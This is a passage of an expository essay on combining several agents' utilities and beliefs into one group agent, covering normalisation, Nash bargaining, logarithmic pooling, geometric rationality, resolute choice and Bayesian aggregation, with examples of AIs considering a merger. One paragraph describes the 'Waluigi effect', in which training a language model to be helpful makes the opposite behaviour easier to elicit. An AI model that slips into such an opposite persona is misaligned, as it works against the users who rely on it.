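The method also has an argument from equality behind it. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord showed in 2020 that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, it gives all members the same chance of changing which option comes out on top. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reports this result but argues against using it to choose a compromise. The paper concerns agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate, but may still cooperate because they reason alike. In one example, two players can each keep to their usual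 action or switch:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither switches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 switches | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only player 2 switches | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both switch | −4 | 2 | −2 |

The two players' utilities have the same variance, so normalising leaves their weights equal. The sum of their utilities is highest when only player 1 switches, but this leaves player 1 worse off than with no compromise, so a rational player 1 would refuse. Treutlein therefore prefers to use a bargaining solution to pick a point on the Pareto frontier, and then work out which weights that point implies.

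A defender of normalisation can answer by first excluding every option that is worse for someone than no deal. In Treutlein's example this leaves only the status quo, and in Alice and Bob's it removes Q if having no deal is worth 0 to each of them. Pivato applies relative utilitarianism to bargaining in this way, as do Peitler and Schlag. They set each member's utility to 0 for no deal and to 1 for the best that member could get from the remaining options.

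But the scale then depends on the disagreement point, so threats can affect the choice again. Suppose Alice can, at no cost to herself, ensure that Bob gets −5 if they reach no deal. His scale now runs from −5 to 8, and the normalised utilities sum to 1.385 for X and 1.369 for Y. The group therefore chooses X with certainty, whereas under Nash's rule the same threat gives Alice only a 25% chance of X. In this case normalising makes the group more vulnerable to threats than bargaining does.

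### Utility as the logarithm of probability

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, get a scale in a quite different way. They draw on active inference, a theory on which an agent predicts the outcomes it aims to bring about. In their model, an agent *is* a probability distribution over outcomes. One that likes cats gives a high probability to finding itself petting a cat, and it acts by drawing an outcome from its distribution. The utility of an outcome is the natural logarithm of its probability:

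U(o) = log P(o)

They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of the training text.

This assumption fixes the scale. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we can't add a constant to all the utilities. Doubling the utilities squares the probabilities, and once we rescale them to add up to 1, the distribution is more sharply peaked. Doubling therefore produces a different agent, although it changes nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

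There are two standard ways to combine several distributions into one. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the probabilities. It amounts to picking a member at random and letting that member decide. *Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the probabilities together after raising each to the power of its member's weight:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

The weights β₁, β₂ and so on are nonnegative and add up to 1, and Z makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of utilities, which is the form of the group utility function in Harsanyi's theorem. Any member with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, because its pooled probability is then also zero.

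Lee and colleagues ask when every member gains from joining. A member gains if its expected utility is higher when the pool generates the outcome than when its own distribution does. Here is a case with two members and three outcomes, built in the same way as the one in their proof:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Expected utility of each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
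| Member 2 alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | −0.33 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 |

Both members gain from logarithmic pooling and lose from linear pooling. Lee and colleagues prove that logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone for any number of members, as long as there are at least three outcomes. Linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off, because outcomes drawn from a distribution have, on average, a higher log probability under that distribution than under any other. When the linear pool lets one member decide, the weighted average of all the members' utilities therefore can't exceed what the deciding member expects for itself.

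With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't make every member gain either. The pooled probability always lies between the members' own, and a member gains only if pooling raises the probability of the outcome it already thinks more likely. If one member gives an outcome 60% and the other gives it 90%, pooling with equal weights gives 78.6%, so the first gains and the second loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. Even with more outcomes, there are some groups for which no positive weights make every member gain. And if a member is itself a group, it can gain from joining while one of its own members loses.

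On its own, each member draws from its distribution instead of always bringing about its favourite outcome, so it gets its second-best a tenth of the time. The gains in the table arise because the pool is more decisive. An expected utility maximiser in full control would pick its favourite every time, and no group could improve on that. Full control is also a more demanding baseline than no deal, since having no deal may be bad for everyone.

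We can turn Alice's and Bob's utilities into probabilities proportional to e^u. Alice then gives X a probability of 98%, and Bob gives Z 95%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives X 33%, Y 55% and Z 12%. If we triple Bob's utilities before converting them, the pool gives Z 82%. In this framework, the tripled utilities describe a more single-minded Bob. A common scale based on log probability thus gives more influence to members with sharply peaked distributions, which is not obviously fair.

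The theory also doesn't fix the weights. Lee and colleagues use equal weights to construct their examples, but if Alice has two thirds of the weight and Bob one third, the pool gives X 72%. Inside a neural network, training or a prompt may in effect set the weights without any agreement between the members.

One of their theorems concerns such changes. Suppose a developer increases the weight of a benevolent persona, nicknamed Luigi, while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost the same. If the other personas that tend in the same direction as Luigi keep their weights, and only one persona opposes Luigi, that persona's weight must rise to offset Luigi's extra influence. They offer this as a model of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite. They add that the personas in the theory need not correspond to anything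 identifiable inside a real language model.

### Is choosing a scale a fairness norm?

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) argue that the 0–1 scale can take the place of bargaining. They add one axiom to Harsanyi's, which requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries if two members have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. The strength of a preference is the difference between the lotteries' utilities on the 0–1 scale. Alice prefers X to Z with strength 1, and Bob prefers Z to X with strength 1, so the pair must be indifferent between X and Z. From these axioms, Karni and Weymark derive relative utilitarianism without considering any other preferences the members might have had.

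Karni and Weymark acknowledge that measuring strength in this way is a normative judgement. It treats people as though they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They quote the economist Lionel Robbins, who held in 1938 that this assumption rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Pivato similarly describes relative utilitarianism as legislating that one bargainer's best attainable outcome is "morally equivalent" to another's. Variance normalisation defines equality as equal spread. Someone who rejects one of these ideas of equality has no reason to accept the scale based on it.

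The other answer is that a common scale can measure how much each person has at stake. Anyone who denies that the dying child in Pearce's example has the most at stake is mistaken about the children. On Harsanyi's view, people can discover such facts through empathy. The group considers fairness only afterwards, when it decides whether to maximise total utility or give priority to the worse off.

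This second answer is convincing when there is evidence about the members beyond their choices among lotteries. Two AIs that know only each other's utility functions have no such evidence. What they know is equally consistent with every ratio between their units of utility, so for them choosing a common scale is the same as choosing the welfare weights.

Even with a correct scale, members who are free to refuse would still need to bargain. Suppose Erik is right that each of Bob's units is worth 2.5 of Alice's. Z then has the highest total, but it is worth 0 to Alice. If she can get 5 on her own, she has no reason to join unless Bob compensates her in some other way.

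## Can a group that values fairness still maximise expected utility?

An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results, but Machina's mother does, and many people think that a fair group sometimes should. The economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known version of this objection to Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). A government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. The utilities are 1 and 0 if the first person gets the good, and 0 and 1 if the second does, and the government is indifferent between the two outcomes. By the independence axiom, it must also be indifferent between either outcome and a fair coin toss. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

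At least one court has taken the same view. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because people with equal rights deserve an equal footing and partly because a lottery prevents favouritism.

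To prefer the toss, the group has to care about the chances themselves; a different attitude to risk would not be enough. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) describes two patients with equal claims to a single kidney. However the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, which is just as good as if the doctor had picked someone. Anyone who judges a lottery only by how good its result would be in each case must therefore see no advantage in the toss. This is true even under some theories that reject the independence axiom, such as those that give extra weight to the worst results.

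Peitler defends the axiom by asking why the toss appeals to us. People may like being treated alike in public, but then a public toss gives them something that a secret one doesn't. A toss also restrains a biased arbitrator, which is unnecessary if the arbitrator is impartial. And it is an obvious way to break a tie, which the axiom allows. Peitler doubts that there is any other reason to prefer the toss, and takes fairness to mean giving everyone's interests equal consideration.

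The point about ties answers Diamond's example as it stands, since the government is already indifferent. It helps less when the tie is not exact.

### Paperclips, staples and cake

Dai imagined an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and they would both fail if they fought a ruinous war or took half the universe each. So both could gain by merging.

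Suppose the merged AI would succeed with probability 0.95 if it made paperclips and 0.94 if it made staples. With equal weights, it would make paperclips, and the staple AI would get nothing. If the staple AI knows this beforehand, it will refuse to merge. Dai thought each AI would insist on something close to an even chance. This assumes they are about equally strong, since an AI that expected to win a war only 30% of the time would settle for slightly more than 30%.

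Changing the weights can't make the merged AI prefer a fair coin toss to both ends of the Pareto frontier. The frontier is a straight line from (0.95, 0) to (0, 0.94), and the toss gives the AIs 0.475 and 0.47, which is the midpoint. A merged AI that maximises a weighted sum will choose one end or the other, unless the weights exactly balance the two ends, in which case it is indifferent between all the points on the line.

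Peitler's preferred bargaining rule, relative utilitarianism, rescales each AI's best chance of achieving its goal to 1. Making staples and making paperclips then tie, so the merged AI may toss a coin. But a small change in the odds can break the tie. If trying to make staples carried a 1% chance of filling the universe with paperclips by accident, the rescaled values would sum to about 1.01 for staples and 1 for paperclips. The merged AI would then choose staples with certainty, and the paperclip AI would refuse to merge.

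Richard Ngo, one of Lee's co-authors, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or doesn't care who gets it. Bob would reject the first arrangement, and Alice would reject the second. Under the third, even a tiny incentive could move all the cake from one to the other.

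One reply is that agents with these utilities should welcome such an arrangement. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the cheaper one to bake for, and their budget buys 100 cakes for the cheaper one or 80 for the other. If they split the budget, each gets 50 cakes half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 45. If they spend it all on whoever is cheaper, each gets 100 cakes half the time and none the other half, for an average of 50. People whose utility is proportional to cake should prefer the second plan, and an agent that weights their utilities equally will choose it.

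Ngo accepts the calculation but thinks the plan fails under slightly less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob both have reasons to misstate their costs, and whoever's dessert turns out to be more expensive has a reason to back out. Outsiders can also exploit the arrangement. An ally of Alice might offer to sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and the agent might then spend Bob's share of the budget on Alice. Bob accepted the risk that his cake would be expensive, but he never agreed to this kind of deal. Ngo takes such problems as signs that expected utility maximisation leaves something out, while others consider them practical details.

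The difficulty is greatest when the frontier is straight. If Alice's and Bob's utilities were the square roots of their shares of one cake, an even split would give a total utility of 1.41, compared with 1 if either took everything, so a maximiser with equal weights would divide the cake evenly without a coin toss. Many real frontiers probably curve, because most people value an extra slice less when they already have plenty. But one house, one kidney or a 60% threshold can still produce a straight frontier.

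### Geometric rationality

The researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom altogether. Under what Garrabrant calls *geometric rationality*, a group first works out each member's expected utility in the usual way, then takes a geometric mean across members. With two members, it maximises

EU₁^w₁ × EU₂^w₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. With equal weights, this ranks lotteries in the same order as Nash's product does when no deal is worth 0 to both members. If one member has all the weight, the group simply maximises that member's expected utility, so ordinary expected utility maximisers are a special case. In Dai's example, both ends of the frontier have a product of 0, while the coin toss has a product of 0.223, so the group strictly prefers to toss.

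Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California, which he would like even more, and they will move there if he gets it. The following utilities fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
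| Alice | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston over Atlanta. But they have to decide before they hear about the job, so they compare two complete plans:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.361 |
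| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

Atlanta is now the better fallback. Bob already has an 80% chance of his favourite outcome, so it seems fair that Alice should get hers if the job falls through. Both plans contain the same 80% chance of California, and under the independence axiom it should make no difference to the choice between Atlanta and Boston. With these utilities, any chance of California above about 8% is enough to reverse the choice. (If the couple could also toss coins, they would choose Atlanta with a probability of 41% when California was impossible. When it was possible, Atlanta would be their fallback for certain.)

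Epstein and Segal reach a related family of rules by replacing the independence axiom with two other conditions. The first is weaker than the axiom. If a group is indifferent between two lotteries, it must also be indifferent between a 30–70 mixture of them and a 70–30 mixture, and likewise for other proportions. The second contradicts the axiom. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries that its members rank in opposite ways, it must strictly prefer an even coin toss between them. Together with continuity and a strong Pareto condition, these imply that the group maximises a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. For two members whom the group treats alike, one such function is

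A × (EU₁² + EU₂²) + 2 × EU₁ × EU₂

where A is at least 0 and less than 1. In Diamond's example, this gives the toss a value of (1 + A)/2 and each sure outcome a value of A, so the toss always wins. When A is 0, the group ranks lotteries by the product. As A approaches 1, the formula approaches the square of the sum, and the advantage of the toss disappears. A group can therefore care about fair chances to a greater or lesser degree. However, any value of A above 0 requires a common unit of utility, because rescaling one member's utilities can change the ranking.

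### Tossing the coin before merging

Dai's two AIs can avoid the problem by handing over their resources, tossing a coin they both trust, and then building an AI that maximises only paperclips or only staples, depending on the result. Each of the two has nearly an even chance of having its goal chosen, and the new AI satisfies all the axioms.

The method works for any point on the frontier. If the members choose a point at a corner, or where the frontier curves outwards, some weights make that point the single best one, so they need no coin. If they choose a point on a straight stretch, they first toss a suitably biased coin to pick one of its two ends. Alice and Bob could carry out their bargain this way, using a coin that gives Y a 62.5% chance.

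Ngo objects that a group satisfying Harsanyi's premises has one weighted sum of its members' utilities, not a lottery over several such sums. This objection applies to the two AIs before the toss, since they strictly prefer tossing to either result. But after the toss there is a single agent with a single utility function, and only this agent acts in the world. We can therefore still expect the merged AI to be an expected utility maximiser.

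A more serious worry is that the toss permanently gives one member priority, even in matters neither had thought of. Two AIs that each want only one thing may not mind this, but Alice and Bob might if they had tossed a coin about where to live and later found that the toss also decided who would give up a career.

### Making fairness part of the outcome

Broome suggested describing outcomes more fully. "The first patient gets the kidney" is then a different outcome from "the first patient gets the kidney after a fair toss". If the group assigns more utility to the second, the toss can have a higher expected utility than simply picking a patient. The group then prefers the toss without violating the independence axiom.

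Bradley and Stefánsson think there is some truth in this, but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether we can do so without contradiction. A contradiction arises easily because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over all lotteries, including one that is certain to yield "the first patient gets the kidney after a fair toss". If that patient was certain to get the kidney, the toss wasn't fair.

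Redescribing the outcomes to include the toss helps only if some member of the group cares about the procedure. If both patients care only about who gets the kidney, each is indifferent between getting it after a toss and getting it without one. By Pareto indifference, which Harsanyi's theorem assumes, the group must be indifferent too, so it can't assign extra utility to the toss. Patients may well care about the procedure, but an AI that wants only staples doesn't.

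The couple's case needs even finer descriptions. These would have to distinguish Atlanta after a chance of California from Atlanta without one, and record how large the chance was, since the couple's choice changes at about 8%. Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory that explicitly treats chances as things people and groups can value. They find that it accounts for Diamond's judgement more robustly than theories that depend on particular attitudes to risk.

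The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends describing outcomes in finer detail in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay that rejects the axiom. Winning nothing can be more disappointing for someone who was almost certain to win a fortune than for someone who never expected to win. These are different outcomes, so people who treat them differently don't violate the axiom. The essay's author replied that if we may add anything to the description of an outcome, no behaviour can ever violate the axiom, so it no longer gives any guidance on what to do.

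Thornley is right about disappointment, since people feel it and would pay to avoid it. But if the only evidence for an added feature is that the group would violate the axiom without it, then calling the group an expected utility maximiser doesn't help us predict its behaviour.

### A preference or a decision rule?

Some critics of Garrabrant accept that the couple's plan is sensible but think it expresses a decision rule rather than a *preference* of the couple's. A group may have good practical reasons to use such a rule, for example because its members can't check one another's claims, but these critics think only a weighted sum has the properties we expect of preferences. On their view, "geometric rationality" is a new name for Nash bargaining that misleads people into thinking it is a rival account of rationality.

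Garrabrant replies by asking why Bob can have preferences when the couple can't. A person also has several kinds of desire, and Garrabrant thinks it can make sense to be fair to those desires in the same way. If the couple can't have preferences because its parts have different aims, Bob may not have preferences either.

The critics also point out that if Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, both might do better than under the plan with Atlanta. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who could transfer utility freely should maximise the sum and then compensate whoever loses out, but the example concerns a decision so large that compensation isn't practical.

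Much of this dispute is about words. If the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities predicts what the couple will do, an observer can treat them as one agent, whatever we call the formula. But there is a practical difference when groups join larger groups. A weighted sum of weighted sums is always another weighted sum. Products combine as neatly only in special cases. Suppose two couples merge, and the value of the product for each couple is d and e if the merger fails. Applying Nash's rule to the couples means maximising

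(EU₁ × EU₂ − d) × (EU₃ × EU₄ − e)

If d and e are 0, this is the product of all four expected utilities. Otherwise it can select a different outcome from the one the four people would reach by bargaining individually. Kulveit wanted a theory that treats a group and its members as the same kind of thing, and weighted sums meet that requirement more easily.

### Choices that leave everyone worse off

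The strongest argument against a group that departs from expected utility theory is that its choices can harm all of its members. Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows this for groups that give priority to members with lower expected utilities. Suppose a group ranks lotteries by adding up the square roots of its members' expected utilities. A fair coin lands, and the group then chooses between an equal and an unequal option:

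| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Alice 4, Bob 4 | Alice 8, Bob 1 |
| Tails | Alice 4, Bob 4 | Alice 1, Bob 8 |

Once the coin has landed, the square roots add up to 4 for the equal option and about 3.8 for the unequal one. The group therefore chooses the equal option whichever way the coin lands, and each member gets 4. But before the toss, Alice and Bob would both have preferred the group to choose the unequal option in either case, since that would have given each of them an expected utility of 4.5. Gustafsson proves that the same problem arises for every rule that replaces the square root with another strictly concave function, as long as the group ignores what happened earlier when it makes each choice.

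The product rule has the same defect. After the toss, the product is 16 for the equal option and 8 for the unequal one. Epstein and Segal give an example that also includes an indivisible good. Two people have one unit of health and two units of money to share. The unit of health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. To maximise the product of their expected utilities, they should toss a coin for the health and take one unit of money each. Each then has an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7.

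Suppose the first person wins the toss. If the group keeps to the plan, the two people's utilities are 12 and 2, with a product of 24. If it gives all the money to the loser instead, their utilities are 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A group that applies the product rule afresh will therefore change the plan. But if it always does this to be fair after the toss, each person's expected utility before the toss is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, which is less than the 7 they would each expect if the group kept to the plan.

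An outsider could also take money from the couple. Suppose they plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, and it does. Someone then offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they now compare only Atlanta and Boston, Boston has the larger product, so they pay for a plan they had already rejected when it was free.

### Keeping to the original plan

All these losses occur because the group reconsiders after learning something. *On The Independence Axiom* explains this using a theorem that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. An agent must satisfy the independence axiom if it always carries out its plans and its choices depend only on what is still possible. The essay argues that the agent can give up the second condition instead of the axiom. If it chooses the best complete plan at the start and keeps to it, nobody can profit by offering it trades halfway through. The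 philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*.

Garrabrant's couple behave this way. When they learn that Bob didn't get the job, they still take into account that he had an 80% chance of it, and they turn down the offer of Boston. Every argument for utility functions that Garrabrant knows of assumes that agents stop caring how things might have gone once they know how things went.

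Epstein and Segal show how to apply this to the division of health and money. After the first person wins, the group still counts the half of the plan in which the second person would have won. If it keeps to the plan, each person's expected utility is 7, and the product is 49. If it gives the loser all the money in this case alone, the expected utilities become 6 and 7.5, and the product falls to 45, so the group keeps to the plan.

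The same reasoning explains why a fair group doesn't keep tossing coins forever. After the first toss in Diamond's example, the loser has already had a fair chance. The two people no longer have equal claims, so the loser can't demand another toss on the same grounds.

Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be any fairer than the lottery of birth. Epstein and Segal reply that nature's lottery may sometimes be the only one a group needs. Suppose doctors could transplant organs without risk or cost. If someone's kidney fails, a group that simply adds utilities is indifferent between leaving things as they are and drawing lots to force a healthy person to swap kidneys. A group that treats nature's lottery as the draw prefers to leave things as they are. But their theory doesn't specify which past draws a group should count.

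Gustafsson uses this point to argue against resolute groups. They need a moment from which to calculate everyone's expected utility, and any choice seems arbitrary. Each decision-maker could start from their own first choice, but if Alice decides after heads and Bob after tails, they will again choose equality both times and both lose. Starting from the beginning of time doesn't work either, because some people might never have existed, which makes their expected utility unclear.

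When members create a superagent by agreement, the obvious starting point is the moment they agreed, because they all existed then and each compared the plan with what they would get otherwise. The choice becomes difficult again when new members join or two superagents merge. The resulting group needs a new starting point, and every reset lets it reconsider in the way that causes the losses.

Gustafsson also objects that a resolute group may knowingly favour the better off. If the coin lands heads, the plan that improved everyone's prospects before the toss gives Alice 8 and Bob 1, when both could have had 4. Someone who cares about the worse off will find this hard to accept, since the toss is over and Bob is the one who needs help. The group can only answer that Bob took the same gamble as Alice and had as much to gain from it.

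Drawing on Gustafsson's work, Thornley raises a related problem for any resolute agent. When the time comes to act, the agent either acts against its own preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them to fit the plan, which does not defend its original preferences. This is a serious problem for a person who wants to depart from the plan, but less so for a group whose preferences came from an agreement about complete plans, because its members never agreed how to rank the remaining options in isolation.

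Once the group has chosen its plan, an expected utility maximiser can often carry it out. With equal weights, the couple's utilities add up to 1.3 for California, 1.1 for Atlanta and 0.8 for Boston. A maximiser of this sum moves to California if possible and otherwise to Atlanta, as planned, and so does any maximiser that gives Bob between 0.78 and 1.75 times Alice's weight. In the example of health and money, the plain sum is 14 if the two people share the money equally and 13 if the loser gets it all, so a maximiser with equal weights has no reason to change the plan after the toss. It is indifferent to who gets the health, so it only has to stick to the result of the toss.

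A group can therefore value fairness and still maximise expected utility if it uses fairness to choose the plan and then keeps the weights that the plan implies. If it instead reapplies a fairness rule at every decision, it can't maximise expected utility.

The two approaches still differ over possibilities that nobody foresaw. Suppose the couple had never thought of California and had settled on Boston by giving Bob twice Alice's weight. A California employer then makes a job offer but withdraws it before they move. A maximiser with fixed weights would still choose Boston. Garrabrant would have them move to Atlanta, because they would have agreed to this if they had considered the possibility in advance. To follow this advice, they would have to work out an agreement they never made, including how likely they would have thought the offer was.

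## What happens when members differ in beliefs or patience?

Alice and Bob may also disagree about how likely the California offer was. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that everyone ranks the same lotteries with the same known probabilities. Many events, such as a financial crisis decades from now, have no probability that everyone must accept. Decision theorists usually handle such cases with Leonard Savage's 1954 framework. An agent who satisfies Savage's axioms acts as if it assigned its own probabilities to states of the world and its own utilities to outcomes, and then maximised expected utility.

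Critch gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

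Now suppose we model the pair as a single agent that averages their beliefs and adds their utilities. It thinks red and green are equally likely, and values a split at 40 and a whole cake for either person at 30. It therefore splits the cake, although both members would rather it didn't.

### Why no other average works

Harsanyi's argument still applies to whole plans. If the pair respects unanimity and maximises expected utility, its value for a plan must be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. Take a plan that yields x if the cake is red and y if it is green. With equal weights, its value is

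[0.9·u₁(x) + 0.1·u₂(x)] + [0.1·u₁(y) + 0.9·u₂(y)]

where u₁ is Alice's utility function and u₂ is Bob's. The first bracket shows how the pair ranks outcomes when the cake is red, and it gives Alice nine times Bob's weight. The second gives Bob nine times Alice's weight. But an agent of Savage's kind has one utility function for both colours, and only the probability in front of it can change. The two brackets fit this form only if Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, if one utility function is a rescaled copy of the other (possibly upside down), or if one person has no weight.

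Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved an early theorem of this kind. Their procedure must satisfy four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all members hold the same belief, so does the group.
- The group's decisions are always Pareto optimal.

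Only dictatorial ways of combining beliefs meet all four, so the group must always adopt the beliefs of one particular member.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considered a single set of preferences, as Harsanyi had, and required the members and the group to satisfy Savage's axioms. With two members, Alice and Bob, whose beliefs differ and whose utility functions are not rescaled copies of each other, a group that prefers one plan to another whenever both members do must have the beliefs and the utility function of one member. If the group must also prefer a plan that one member prefers and the other finds equally good, even copying one member fails, because a group that copies Alice is indifferent whenever she is, even when Bob has a preference. In larger groups there can be exceptions if some members' beliefs or utilities are combinations of the others'.

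### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

One response is to deny that the group should respect every unanimous preference. Alice and Bob both want the robot to follow the colour of the cake, but Alice wants this because she expects the cake to be red, and Bob because he expects it to be green. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) uses the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement on a preference but not on the reasons for it.

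Mongin argues that a social observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that people's preferences alone don't supply one. Everyone might want a new bridge without having considered how it would redirect trade. The observer therefore has to look at the reasons behind the preferences, and if these contradict each other, the observer has no shared reason to adopt. This can happen even when everyone is rational and each person's reasons are good on their own.

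*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the point with a duel. Two gentlemen each assign utility 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting and prefers the duel. But whoever wins, their utilities will add up to −4. Similarly, in the cake example, Alice and Bob together expect 54 from their plan, but no division of the cake gives them more than 40.

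This is a good reason for a government or an arbitrator to ignore the agreement. It has less force for members who are free to refuse. The gentlemen's agreement may give society no reason to favour a duel, but each gentleman still has a reason to turn down any arrangement that forbids it.

### Averaging beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues keep the unanimity condition only for plans whose consequences have probabilities that all members agree on. If everyone is indifferent between two such plans, the group must be too. They prove that this holds if and only if the group's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. (The theorem needs a rich enough set of events, and further conditions to rule out negative weights.)

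Surprisingly, the condition restricts the group's beliefs even though it applies only where the members' beliefs coincide. The proof begins with an event that every member considers exactly 50% likely. Each member is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't. The group must also be indifferent, so it must give the event a probability of 50%. With enough events of this kind, the group's probability for any event must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities for it.

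Brandl derives a rule in which the group averages its members' beliefs equally and adds up their utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1. If the axioms don't require equal treatment, each member has one weight for beliefs and another for utilities. These can differ, so an expert could have a large weight for beliefs and a small one for utilities.

An example in Brandl's paper shows why a new member's preference shouldn't always break a tie. Plan f yields a in the first state of the world and b in the second, while plan g yields c in both.

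| | Chance of first state | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Value of f | Value of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bill | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

Ann is indifferent between f and g, and Bill prefers f, but they value f so highly only because they expect different states. If we average their beliefs and average their utilities, g is clearly better.

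Averaging members' probabilities can also fail to combine what they know. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) point out in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that members may agree on a probability only because each lacks information another has. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes. Alice has seen that the first is empty, and Bob has seen that the third is empty. Both give the middle box a 50% chance, so averaging also gives 50%, even though their combined information shows that the prize is there.

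Another problem with averaging is that the group's belief after new evidence depends on whether the members average before or after they update. Suppose Alice gives red a probability of 90% and Bob gives it 10%, and they then receive a clue that is twice as likely if the cake is red as if it is not. If they average first and then update by Bayes' rule, the group's probability for red rises from 50% to 66.7%. If they update first, Alice reaches 94.7% and Bob 18.2%, for an average of 56.5%.

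A geometric average, the logarithmic pooling that Lee and colleagues use, avoids this. With equal weights, the group reaches 66.7% in either order. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that, given continuity and a minimal form of unanimity, a group that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule must combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically.

Pivato and Tchouante object to settling beliefs and values with the same theorem, because the group's beliefs should depend on evidence, while how much each member's interests count is an ethical question. Their solution relies on events whose probabilities almost everyone agrees on. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature will still nearly agree that its sixth decimal digit has a 50% chance of being even. If the group respects unanimity only about plans that depend on such events, its utility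 function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, but its beliefs can be anything. A separate condition constrains beliefs, using plans with only two possible outcomes, which all members rank the same way. This separation seems right for a public body, which can consult experts about the facts without giving their interests extra weight.

### Two AIs and a safe

None of these repairs guarantees that members will want to join. Dai imagined two AIs that find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try to open it the next day, but each attempt costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is.

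If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its own attempt, which is more than 2, so both try. If they merge into an AI with the average of their beliefs, the new AI gives each combination a probability of 45%. It then expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from an attempt, so it tries neither. Each of the original AIs can foresee this and will refuse to merge.

We can defend the merged AI's caution. At most one combination is correct, so if each AI benefits only from its own guess, the two attempts bring in at most 3 and cost 4. This is spurious unanimity again, and an impartial observer might well be glad that the merged AI kept the money. But the two AIs decide whether to merge, and each thinks merging would mean giving up a good bet because of the other's mistake.

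### Weights that follow the evidence

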